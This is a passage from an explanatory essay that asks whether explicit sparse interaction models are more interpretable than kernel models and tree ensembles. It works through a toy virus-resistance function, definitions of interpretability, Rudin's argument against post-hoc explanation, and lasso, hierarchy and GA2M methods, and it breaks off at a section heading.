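# Are Explicit Sparse Interaction Models More Interpretable Than Kernel Models and Tree Ensembles?

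## The claim and the three kinds of model it compares

An explicit sparse interaction model is a formula that predicts by adding up a short list of terms. Each term depends on one measured quantity or on a few jointly, and a coefficient or curve shows its size. Researchers propose these models for medical diagnosis, credit scoring and other work where somebody has to check the reasoning behind a prediction. The usual comparison is with two other families, kernel models and tree ensembles. Kernel models predict by comparing a new case with the cases in the training data. Tree ensembles add up or average the outputs of many decision trees. Both can represent the same joint effects as the explicit formula, but without listing those effects as separate terms, so both have a reputation as "black boxes".

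The claim is that a model that lists its joint effects is more interpretable (roughly, easier for a person to understand) than one that does not. This combines several claims, some mathematical and some about people, and some can be true even if others are false.

### Features, main effects and interactions

A feature is one measured input, such as a patient's age or the level of a protein in the blood. A predictor is a rule that turns the values of the features into an output. Training means choosing the numbers inside the rule so that its outputs fit examples with known answers. Take a predictor with two features, x1 and x2, each equal to 0 or 1:

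f = 2 + 3x1 + x2 + 4x1x2

For example, let x1 and x2 record whether a virus carries each of two mutations, and let f be its resistance to a drug, in made-up units. Only four inputs are possible.

| x1 | x2 | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

The first mutation alone raises resistance by 3, and the second alone raises it by 1. If the two effects simply added up, a virus with both would score 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The formula gives 10. The extra 4 belongs to neither mutation and appears only when both are present. One line of arithmetic isolates it from the outputs, without any look at the formula:

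10 − 5 − 3 + 2 = 4

(The 2 goes back in because 5 and 3 each contain the baseline, while 10 contains it only once.)

The same arithmetic tests whether the output of any predictor with two features of this kind is a sum of separate effects. If the output is g(x1) + h(x2), for any functions g and h, the calculation gives [g(1) + h(1)] − [g(1) + h(0)] − [g(0) + h(1)] + [g(0) + h(0)] = 0. A nonzero result therefore means that no such sum can reproduce the four outputs. The predictor then contains an interaction, which is a joint effect of two or more features that no sum of separate effects can express. The parts that depend on one feature alone, here 3x1 and x2, are the main effects. The number of features in an interaction is its order, so 4x1x2 has order two.

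Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give a general definition in which a group of features interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of terms that each leave out a member of the group. Multiplication is neither necessary nor sufficient for an interaction. Their example sin(x1 + x2) is an interaction without multiplication. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, give the example log(x1²x3), which looks like an interaction but equals the sum 2 log(x1) + log(x3).

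An interaction also changes what the main effects mean. Grouping the x1 terms in the running function gives f = (2 + x2) + (3 + 4x2)x1. The first mutation adds 3 when the second is absent and 7 when it is present, so the coefficient 3 is the first mutation's effect only in viruses that lack the second.

Experimenters met this problem long before machine learning. As Tsang and colleagues recount, John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert used factorial designs, which test every combination of conditions, in agricultural trials at Rothamsted in the nineteenth century. Ronald Fisher argued in the 1920s that only such designs give information about interactions. With the running function, for example, someone who changes one mutation at a time observes 2, 5 and 3, predicts 6 for the double mutant, and cannot notice the error without testing both mutations together.

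### What each kind of model stores

After training, an explicit model consists of the terms it kept and a coefficient for each. For the running function, the coefficients are 2, 3, 1 and 4, each labeled with the features it multiplies. *Fast and More Powerful Selective Inference for Sparse High-order Interaction Model* (Das, Duy and colleagues, 2021) gives a larger example: y = β1z3 + β2z5 + β3z2z6 + β4z1z2z5z9. This model has two main effects, one pair and one interaction of order four. Nine features allow 255 terms of order four or less, and training has set all but four of the coefficients to zero. In other explicit models, a term is a curve or a surface instead of a product. The GA2M of Lou and colleagues sums functions of single features and of selected pairs, and the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a fast implementation of the same idea. These models store the heights of each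 curve and surface.

A kernel model stores training examples and predicts the output for a new input x as a weighted sum of similarities, a1·k(x, first example) + a2·k(x, second example) and so on, where the kernel k is a formula that scores how alike two inputs are. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola review the theorem behind this form in *Kernel methods in machine learning*. For a large class of training problems, a weighted sum over the training examples is as good as any other solution, even when the kernel implies infinitely many features, so training only has to find the weights. Fitting the four outputs exactly with the kernel (1 + x1z1 + x2z2)², where z is the stored example, gives weights of 8/3, −1, −5/3 and 2 on (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The input (1,1) has similarities 1, 4, 4 and 9 to those examples, so the weighted sum is 10, the correct output. None of the four weights equals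 the interaction. A support vector machine, a popular kernel classifier, keeps only the examples with nonzero weights.

A decision tree is a flow chart. Each branching point compares one feature with a threshold, and each end point, or leaf, holds a number. A random forest averages many trees grown on random samples of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. Both methods store thresholds and leaf values. Two trees can represent the running function. The first outputs 2 when x1 is 0 and 5 when x1 is 1. The second outputs 0 when x2 is 0; otherwise it outputs 1 when x1 is 0 and 5 when x1 is 1. For (1,1) the sum is 5 + 5 = 10. The sums for the other three inputs are also correct, and again no leaf holds a 4. Practical ensembles often contain hundreds of trees, most of them deeper than these.

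The formula, the four weighted examples and the two trees give the same output for every possible input, so they are the same function. If the formula is more interpretable, it must be because of its form and what a person can get out of that form.

### Who makes the claim, and in what words

Das, Ito and colleagues (2019) make the whole argument in a single passage of *An interpretable machine learning model for diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*. They describe kernel methods as accurate "at the expense of losing model interpretability", say the same of boosted trees, and propose instead a weighted sum of short rules. A rule could apply when one protein lies between 1.0 and 2.0, a second is at least 0.5 and a third is at most 0.8. On blood-protein data from 151 people, their model reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.73 for a single decision tree (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with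 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfection). They support the accuracy claim with these numbers, but the interpretability claim mainly by comparing pictures. The picture beside their rules shows the same single tree, which they already count as interpretable, rather than a support vector machine or a forest.

Lou and colleagues likewise call boosted trees, bagged trees and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel "hard to interpret for the user". They exempt pairwise terms because a function of two features can be shown on a heat map, a coloured grid, so a model with no larger terms "is still intelligible". The software paper *InterpretML* makes the same point about EBMs, where pairwise terms raise accuracy "while maintaining intelligibility". In *The Kernel Interaction Trick* (2019), Agrawal, Trippe and colleagues describe adding product terms to a linear model "while still retaining the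 interpretability of linear regression", but they state this as background and do not argue for it. In an applied paper, *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), sparse interaction models predict less well than neural networks but "were more explainable". The reason given is that their pairwise coefficients translate into the extra risk from two exposures together.

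Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, note that a second-degree polynomial kernel is equivalent to using all main effects and all pairwise interactions, but that the usual solution method never produces their coefficients, so "interpretation in terms of the original features is lost". They propose a partial remedy. Agrawal and Broderick (2021), in *The SKIM-FA Kernel*, acknowledge that random forests and neural networks contain interactions but find it "unclear how to access the effects".

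In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) call the view that ensembles are opaque a "folklore recognition" and observe that it lacked a rigorous mathematical account. A person can trace the path of a case through one tree but not through an ensemble. That alone does not settle how much harder the ensemble is to explain, or for which kinds of explanation.

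The interpretability of kernel models is also disputed. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) treats the similarity weights as the explanation, because they show how much each past case contributes to a new prediction. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) considers a kernel method transparent when it assigns one kernel to each group of features and keeps only a few groups, so that a biologist can see which pathways the predictions depend on. Neither explanation provides the 4, but whether that matters depends on what the person wanted to know.

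### Six premises

The usual claim depends on six premises. Four are about the model, one is about how the model relates to the data, and one is about the people who read the model.

1. An explicit model's parameters are its interactions. Whoever holds the stored numbers has the joint effects already and needs no further computation. For the running function this is plainly so, since the stored 4 is the 4 that 10 − 5 − 3 + 2 produces. It is less plain when a term is a free-form surface over two features, because such a surface can also absorb part of the main effects.

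2. The interactions are few enough to read. Without sparsity this fails quickly: Agrawal and colleagues count roughly 1,250 coefficients for 50 features and 125,000 for 500. With sparsity it depends on the fitting method. On a dataset of car fuel consumption with six features, their own method kept four terms, while two standard alternatives kept thirteen and fourteen. A short list can also hold unreadable items. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, grants that GA2Ms have the standing of "glass-box models" and objects that their pairwise surfaces come out so irregular in practice that nobody can check them against domain knowledge.

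3. Each listed interaction has one meaning. Agrawal and Broderick show the difficulty with a trivial change: add 5 to a main effect, subtract 5 from the interaction, and every prediction stays the same while the list does not. Some convention has to choose among the possible lists. In the running function, merely recording the mutations as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 changes the interaction coefficient.

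4. Kernel models and tree ensembles do not yield their interactions as readily. The weight here falls on "as readily", because the kernel and tree versions of the running function both contain the full interaction. Agrawal and colleagues in fact rewrote their own explicit model as a kernel to save computing time, then recovered individual coefficients from it by evaluating it at a few chosen inputs. Explicit form is no guarantee of easy answers, either. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that for sums of small neural networks with interactions of a fixed order, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction is already intractable in the worst case. Their result turns more hopeful when the interactions are sparse and overlap little.

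5. The listed interactions describe the data. A coefficient can be an exact fact about the model and a poor guide to viruses or patients. In their 2021 paper, Das and colleagues warn of "cherry-picking": a procedure that searches a vast number of candidate terms and keeps the strongest will keep some that are strong by luck, and ordinary significance tests ignore the search. Implicit models have their own version of the trouble. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports that random forests introduced small spurious interactions between features whose true effects simply added up. This premise matters most to a scientist. An auditor who only wants to know what the model does can manage without it.

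6. People who see the interactions understand the model better and decide better. None of the other five premises implies this one, and no theorem can establish it; it takes experiments with people. A list may be short, correct and unambiguous, and a reader may still go wrong with it. Anyone who looks at f = 2 + 3x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 and takes 3 to be the effect of the first mutation in general will be wrong about every virus that carries the second, with all the right numbers in front of them.

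## What "interpretable" can mean for a model with interactions

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers call models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that the term covers several distinct ideas. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still treats the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question.

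The choice of definition decides which model comes out ahead. Three hard cases show this:

- A large explicit model has 10,000 pairwise terms, each with a visible coefficient. It needs only 142 features, which form 10,011 pairs.
- The small kernel model from the virus example stores four viruses, with weights of 8/3, −1, −5/3 and 2.
- A shallow tree branches on the first mutation and then on the second. Its four leaves hold 2, 3, 5 and 10.

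The kernel model and the tree both compute the running function, f = 2 + 3x1 + x2 + 4x1x2.

### Working through a model and understanding its parts

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and parameters and work through, in reasonable time, every calculation that produces a prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether training provably reaches a unique solution.

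| | 10,000 pairwise terms | Four-point kernel model | Shallow tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating the whole model | Too many coefficients to hold in mind | Four weights and one similarity formula | Three branching points and four leaves |
| Simulating one prediction | 45 pairs for a virus with ten mutations | Four similarities, four products, one sum | Two comparisons |
| Decomposability | Each coefficient belongs to a named pair | The weights have no meaning of their own | Each branch and leaf has a plain description |
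| Algorithmic transparency | A linear model in its terms, with known conditions for a unique solution | Four equations with exactly one solution | The usual algorithm picks one split at a time and may miss the best tree |

The tree ranks highest on simulatability and the large explicit model lowest. Lipton concludes that no linear model, rule list or decision tree is interpretable merely because of its type, since a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the computation needed for one prediction. With features coded 0 and 1, most of the 10,000 terms are zero for any one virus, so a patient person with a calculator could check a single prediction, even though nobody could take in the whole model.

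The explicit model ranks above the kernel model on decomposability because each of its coefficients is the extra resistance from two named mutations. The kernel model puts a weight of −1 on the virus that carries only the first mutation, but that virus has a resistance of 5, and none of its properties correspond to the −1. The tree ranks last on algorithmic transparency, although some slower algorithms search for a provably minimal tree.

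Later papers use Lipton's terms differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) takes algorithmic transparency to mean that a user understands how the model gets from input to output. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the answer of the most similar stored example, meets this definition, and the four-point kernel model should too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three notions, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. The kernel model is a counterexample if simulating means only doing the arithmetic, because anyone can compute the 10 from its weights without knowing what the −1 stands for. The nesting holds only if simulating also requires understanding the steps.

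Much of the explicit model's poor simulatability comes from its size. Comparing the four-term running formula with the four-point kernel model is fairer, since each stores four numbers and a person can work through either in a minute. At equal size, the explicit form's main advantage is decomposability.

### Why interaction terms cannot be read alone

Interactions weaken that property. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines decomposability more strictly than Lipton does, requiring that a person can analyse each component independently. The formula 2 + 3x1 + x2 meets this requirement because the first mutation adds 3 in every virus. If the formula also includes 4x1x2, the first mutation adds 3 when the second is absent and 7 when it is present, so neither 3x1 nor 4x1x2 is enough to determine its effect. In the large explicit model, each mutation belongs to as many as 141 pairs,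 and its effect is its main coefficient plus the coefficients of all pairs whose other mutation is present. A virologist therefore can't read a mutation's effect from any single line in the list, even though every line is clearly labelled.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, nevertheless use a GA2M as their example of modularity, meaning that a person can interpret meaningful parts of the model independently. They read its single-feature terms as curves and its pairwise terms as heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) objects that once an additive model includes pairwise terms, a prediction no longer splits into one contribution per feature, and no single plot shows how a feature affects the prediction. In a GA2M of bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour of day is spread over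 one curve and seven heat maps. Both positions are defensible, because a heat map shows what its term adds to the sum but not how the prediction changes when a feature changes.

Two methods restore one number per feature. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) divides each pairwise term equally between its two features. In the running formula as written, the first mutation then adds 5 to a double mutant and the second adds 3, on top of the baseline of 2. The 5 is the average of 3 and 7, so it is not the first mutation's effect in any actual virus. The bicycle paper proposes conditional effects, with one curve for the hour on working days and another on days off. For the viruses, the first mutation would add 3 or 7 and the second would always add 1. It would be equally exact for the second to add 1 or 5 and the first always 3. The double mutant's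 8 points above the baseline can therefore be divided as 5 and 3, 7 and 1, or 3 and 5. All three divisions reproduce the prediction, whereas an additive model without interactions allows only one.

Even there, a coefficient has to be interpreted in light of the other features in the model. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

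### Definitions that depend on the reader

Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. All three forms of the running function have the same predictive accuracy, and each can be described exactly, if necessary by computing 10 − 5 − 3 + 2. They therefore differ only in relevance, which depends on the audience. A virologist who studies how mutations combine wants the interaction effect, 4. A doctor with one patient may prefer to see the most similar past cases, which the kernel model already stores. The list of 10,000 coefficients describes its model perfectly, but it is of little use to either of them until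 someone sorts or shortens it.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and calls for experiments to measure it. The most direct test has experts do their real task. A cheaper one gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output (forward simulation) or working out which change to the input would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). Researchers may also use a proxy such as the number of terms, but only once experiments with people have validated it. Suppose the counterfactual task is to bring a double mutant's resistance down to 5. With the tree, a person finds the leaf that predicts 5 and reads the path to it. With the formula they have to recompute a sum, and with the kernel model they have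 to recompute the similarities as well. It is only a guess that the tree therefore takes the least effort and the kernel model the most, and by Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard it needs testing. They also ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few stored examples, and leave the question open.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treat interpretability as a latent property that nobody can set or measure directly. Researchers can vary the number of features or show and hide the coefficients, and then measure whether people predict the model's output, follow its advice or catch its mistakes. These outcomes need not change together, and in their experiments they did not, so the three hard cases may rank differently on each outcome and have no overall order.

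*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) formally defines interpretability as inference equivariance. A person can run the model and translate its output into familiar terms, or translate the input first and work out the answer themselves. If both routes give the same answer for every input, the model is interpretable to that person. If they agree only for some inputs, it is partly interpretable. Checking this directly takes four comparisons for the running function and 2^142 for the large explicit model. The basic definition refers only to inputs and outputs, so it cannot distinguish between the formula, the kernel model and the tree. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) instead treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form. The claim that explicit models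 are more interpretable needs a definition based on form, or evidence that people do better with one form of the same function than with another.

### Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also defines interpretability by form. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls a model interpretable if it is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about the domain. Rudin, Chen and colleagues write this as an optimization problem in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). Training minimizes the average error plus C times an interpretability penalty, subject to an interpretability constraint. C sets how much accuracy the user will give up for interpretability, and the domain determines the penalty and the constraint. The large explicit model satisfies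 a constraint that allows only pairwise terms, but it is too large to meet any serious sparsity constraint. The shallow tree easily qualifies as interpretable, and the four-point kernel model might qualify as reasoning from past cases, which Rudin accepts as an interpretable form.

Her best-known argument is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". It has six steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of what a black box does.
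2. An explanation completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box.
3. Nobody would then need the black box, which would itself count as interpretable.
4. But the black box is not interpretable, which is why somebody wanted an explanation.
5. So the explanation is wrong for some inputs.
6. Users do not know which inputs. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and they can trust neither.

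She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start. An empirical claim also supports this: with meaningful tabular features, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

Exact decompositions challenge the argument. Yang and colleagues convert a trained tree ensemble into main effects and interactions, without changing any prediction, by grouping the leaves according to the features on the path to each. In the two-tree version of the running function, the first tree involves only x1 and gives 2 + 3x1. In the second tree, the two leaves that involve both mutations hold 1 and 5, which together give x2 + 4x1x2. Adding the two trees gives the running formula. Yang and colleagues also use averages to decide how much of an interaction belongs in the main effects, which changes the coefficients but not the sum. The decomposition is a post-hoc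 explanation, because a separate method computes it after training, yet it is correct for every input.

Step 2 is true only if "equal" means computing the same function, because the decomposition and the ensemble have different forms. Rudin relies on a similar distinction elsewhere in the same paper. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that a model can match another's predictions while computing them differently. Step 3 still holds, since anyone with the formula can use it instead of the trees. But then step 4 is false for this ensemble, because it was already interpretable by Rudin's own standard.

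What survives is an argument about length. A full decomposition over p features has up to 2^p − 1 terms. Yang and colleagues stop at trees of depth three because interactions among four or more features become hard or impossible to process. Even at depth two there can be p(p + 1)/2 terms, which for 142 features is 10,153, and the result is the large explicit model again. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) is more hopeful and holds that such decompositions often consist essentially of main effects and pairs. Where that is so, the ensemble escapes Rudin's argument. (Whether a short list also makes further explanations cheap to compute is a separate matter, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) questions it.)

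Step 5 also treats an incomplete explanation as a wrong one. "The two mutations interact with strength 4" is exactly true of the kernel model, though nobody could rebuild the model from that sentence. Rudin raises a separate objection, that some explanations leave out too much to be useful. Her example is an image classifier whose heat maps looked almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". This problem has to be shown case by case.

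*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) disputes what follows from step 6. It argues that an approximate explanation can still give functional understanding, and cites an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a change in the input would change the output. The running function's best approximation without an interaction, counting all four viruses equally, is 1 + 5x1 + 3x2. This gives 1, 6, 4 and 9 where the model gives 2, 5, 3 and 10. Every value is off by 1, but the four viruses are still in the right order. The approximation is therefore enough for a doctor who needs only the order, but not for a virologist studying the interaction, which it sets to zero.

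### Inspecting a model, trusting it and learning about the world

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that interpretable models simplify the world just as post-hoc explanations simplify a model, so both are open to the same complaint. This is true for a scientist, who wants to understand the world, but not for an auditor, who wants to understand the model and can read an explicit one directly.

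Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, show why the scientist's position is harder. Reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither measures whether the model works the way the phenomenon does, so perfect scores on both would not establish a mechanism. Suppose an unmeasured third mutation occurs in exactly those viruses that carry the other two, and causes all of the extra resistance. The function in the running example then predicts perfectly, and its interaction is exactly 4, but the two measured mutations do not interact biologically. Only outside evidence could reveal this, such as an experiment on a double mutant without the third mutation. Oh and Jin direct their argument at post-hoc explanations, but it applies equally to explicit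 models, whose visible coefficients guarantee only faithfulness. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, blame many needless disputes in the field on confusion between being true to the model and being true to the data.

Interpretability is also separate from trust. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". Murdoch and colleagues recount the case of a GA2M trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients, in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The model had learned a real pattern in the records, because asthmatic patients died less often when hospitals treated them aggressively. Using it to decide who needed a hospital bed would have been dangerous. The researchers found the problem by inspecting the model, which gave them a reason to trust it less.

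Lipton points out that trust has several meanings too. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, good test results are enough and nobody needs to read the coefficients. If it means willingness to hand over control, people need to know which cases the model gets wrong and whether a human would have got them right. Visible coefficients can help with that only if somebody notices the bad one. The pneumonia model had 46 features, and the asthma effect was surprising enough for anyone who knew medicine to notice. If the same error were in one of 10,000 pairwise terms, people could still inspect that term but would be much less likely to find the error.

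## How explicit models find, limit and display their interactions

A set of p features contains p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and they also form about 166 million groups of three. A model with a coefficient for every pair would be hard to fit and hard to read. When a dataset has fewer examples than the model has coefficients, many different sets of coefficients usually fit the data perfectly, so the data can't be used to choose between them. An explicit model therefore needs a rule for leaving terms out. This rule determines how many terms the model includes and which interactions it can never include.

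### How a penalty removes terms

The most common rule is the lasso, a form of regression that charges for every coefficient. Training minimizes

½ × (average squared error) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

The second part is the L1 penalty. Users choose its strength, λ, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out examples (cross-validation). When the candidates are all main effects and all pairwise products, *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2013) calls the method the all-pairs lasso.

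The virus example shows how terms disappear. Lasso software usually rescales each feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the four kinds of virus are equally common, this means recording a mutation as 1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. With z1 and z2 for the rescaled features, the running function becomes

f = 5 + 2.5z1 + 1.5z2 + 1z1z2

The outputs are still 2, 5, 3 and 10. The lasso moves each coefficient except the constant toward zero by λ and stops at zero, so a coefficient that would be c without the penalty becomes sign(c) × max(|c| − λ, 0). With λ = 0.5 the model is 5 + 2z1 + 1z2 + 0.5z1z2. With λ = 1 it is 5 + 1.5z1 + 0.5z2, and the interaction has gone. (When features are correlated, the same formula applies to one coefficient at a time, and training repeats it until nothing changes.)

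The zeros are exact because the penalty rises at a constant rate. Moving a coefficient away from zero reduces the error by at most |c| per unit and raises the penalty by λ per unit, so the coefficient stays at zero if |c| is no larger than λ. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients barely increases near zero, so it shrinks coefficients but rarely makes one exactly zero.

The surviving coefficients are too small, however. With λ = 0.5 the four outputs are 2.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 8.5, which give an interaction of 8.5 − 5.5 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 2, half the true value. Premise 1 still holds, since the reader can take the model's interaction straight from the list, but training has shrunk that interaction by design.

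### What a hierarchy rule adds, and what it misses

The lasso can keep an interaction while dropping its main effects. Many statisticians forbid this by requiring hierarchy. Strong hierarchy allows an interaction into the model only if both of its main effects are included, while weak hierarchy requires at least one.

Bien and his co-authors add a limit to the all-pairs lasso. For each feature, the absolute values of its interactions may not add up to more than the absolute value of its main effect, so a feature with no main effect can have no interactions. In the rescaled running function, the interaction of 1 is smaller than both main effects, 2.5 and 1.5, so the limit changes nothing. With the mutations recorded as 0 and 1, the interaction of 4 would exceed both main effects. The best solution is hard to find under this limit, so the published method loosens it. It writes each main effect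 as the difference of two nonnegative numbers and sets the limit to their sum. Both numbers can be large even when their difference is small, so features with weak main effects can still have a strong interaction. Bien and his co-authors prove that strong hierarchy still holds with probability one.

Lim and Hastie (2013), in *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization*, get the same result from the penalty alone. For two features, leaving out some constants, it is

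λ × ( |a1| + |a2| + √(b1² + b2² + c²) )

Here c is the interaction, and each main effect is the sum of two parts, such as a1 + b1 for the first feature. The square root has a sharp corner only where b1, b2 and c are all zero. Training therefore sets all three to zero or keeps all three, so a model that includes the interaction always includes both main effects. The software, glinternet, can also stop once it has found the number of interactions the user requested.

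One argument for hierarchy is that, without it, a model's form can depend on where a feature's scale places zero. The formula 2 + x2 + 4x1x2 has no separate x1 term, so x1 has an effect at every value of x2 except 0. That may be sensible if 0 means that a mutation is absent. But if x2 is a temperature, the zero is arbitrary, and switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit introduces a separate x1 term. Another argument, from the statistician David Cox, is that features with large main effects are more likely to have appreciable interactions. This helps in choosing where to start the search when 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs.

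The most practical argument for hierarchy is that it can reduce the number of features that must be measured for each new case. Fifteen coefficients can describe all the main effects and pairs of five features, or they can describe fifteen pairs with no feature in common, which requires thirty measurements per case. Bien and colleagues compared the hierarchical lasso with the all-pairs lasso on 572 olive oil samples, where the task was to recognize oil from Southern Apulia by its content of eight fatty acids. With five coefficients, the hierarchical lasso needed four of the acids on average and the all-pairs lasso needed six.

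The cost of the rule is that it can miss a pure interaction, one without main effects. Suppose a virus has a resistance of 6 with neither mutation or with both, but 4 with exactly one, as might happen if each mutation repaired the damage from the other. Average resistance is then 5 with the first mutation and 5 without it, and the same is true of the second. In the rescaled features the function is 5 + z1z2. A procedure that selects main effects first, and then considers only pairs among them, has no reason to test this pair. (Recorded as 0 and 1, the same function is 6 − 2x1 − 2x2 + 4x1x2, so even whether an interaction is pure depends on the coding.)

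Bien and colleagues simulated such cases with 100 observations and 30 features, which form 435 pairs. When only interactions affected the response, the all-pairs lasso predicted better than the hierarchical lasso. When some features had main effects and only the others had interactions, the hierarchical lasso predicted better, which surprised them. The main effects made up three quarters of the signal, and the all-pairs lasso did poorly at picking them out among the 435 products. It still identified the true interactions better than the hierarchical lasso did, so it would have been the better choice for a scientist who wanted to find them, despite its less accurate predictions.

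### Curves and heat maps

The GA2M of Lou and colleagues needs no hierarchy rule for pairs, because it checks every one of them. The Explainable Boosting Machine follows the same plan:

1. Fit the main effects. The algorithm sorts the values of each continuous feature into up to 256 bins and boosts small trees that each use a single feature. All the trees for one feature add up to one curve.
2. Rank the pairs. It subtracts the curves' predictions from the data, which leaves the residuals. For each pair it cuts both features once, which divides the plane into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each. It tries every position of the two cuts, and the smallest remaining error is the pair's score. Lou and colleagues call this step FAST.
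3. Fit the top pairs. It freezes the curves and boosts small trees on the residuals, using only the K best pairs. Each tree makes three cuts across its two features.
4. Order the terms for display, by how much each one's contribution varies over the data.

On the running function, the first step gives the best approximation without an interaction, which leaves residuals of 1, −1, −1 and 1. One cut per mutation separates the four viruses, so the pair gets a perfect score, and the heights in its heat map equal these residuals. No single height equals 4, but a reader can calculate it as 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1. A GA2M thus satisfies premise 1 with one line of arithmetic, at least for features with two values. The pure interaction is no harder to find, because the curves are flat and the residuals are again 1, −1, −1 and 1. FAST could rank a finer checkerboard too low, because it would mostly average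 out within the quadrants.

The crude scoring saves a lot of time. On an artificial problem with 10,000 examples, running FAST and fitting the curves took about 10 seconds in total, while the most accurate competing method took almost a week. FAST ranked ten of the eleven true pairs at the top.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes how a doctor would view the pneumonia model with the asthma effect. The model's 56 terms are displayed as 46 graphs, one for each feature, and ten heat maps, for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. The paper recommends putting them in a scrollable list. The single-feature graphs all use the same vertical scale and have error bars from 100 refits on resampled data. One heat map shows how age and cancer interact. Among patients with cancer, the added risk is highest for the youngest, while among the others it rises with age.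 Someone who knows medicine can check that pattern, and could probably check all ten heat maps.

Their second model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, which leaves 500 terms for pairs if every feature has its own graph. For each of three patients, the paper shows the six terms that add most to the risk. All eighteen are single-feature graphs, so the examples show no interactions. Caruana and colleagues argue that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, and that sorting them makes each prediction intelligible. That is reasonable for a doctor with one patient, but nobody could audit the whole list, as with the 10,000-pair model, and the pairs are the terms a reader is least likely to reach.

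### Coefficients with an uncertainty

Bayesian methods provide a margin of error for each coefficient, which the lasso does not. They start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which coefficient values are plausible before seeing the data. They then use the data to update the prior to a posterior distribution, which has an average and a standard deviation for each coefficient.

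Agrawal and colleagues use a prior with a scale κ for each feature. The typical size of feature i's main effect is proportional to κi, and that of its interaction with feature j is proportional to κi × κj. If the data push κi close to zero, the main effect and every interaction of feature i shrink together, which is a softer form of hierarchy. The prior still permits a pure interaction, because a feature with a large κ can have a main effect near zero. The recommended shortcut excludes pure interactions because it finds the strongest main effects first and then examines only the pairs among them.

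The posterior averages are almost never exactly zero, so the short list needs a separate cut-off. Agrawal and colleagues list a term if its average lies more than 2.59 standard deviations from zero. An interaction of 4 would qualify if its standard deviation were 1, but not if it were 2. On the car data, the four listed terms were weight, horsepower, acceleration and the product of weight and horsepower. Each comes with a margin of error, which makes it more informative than a coefficient alone. However, the computer recovers each number from a kernel on request, so this explicit model meets premise 1 only after a further computation.

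### Letting a neural network choose the terms

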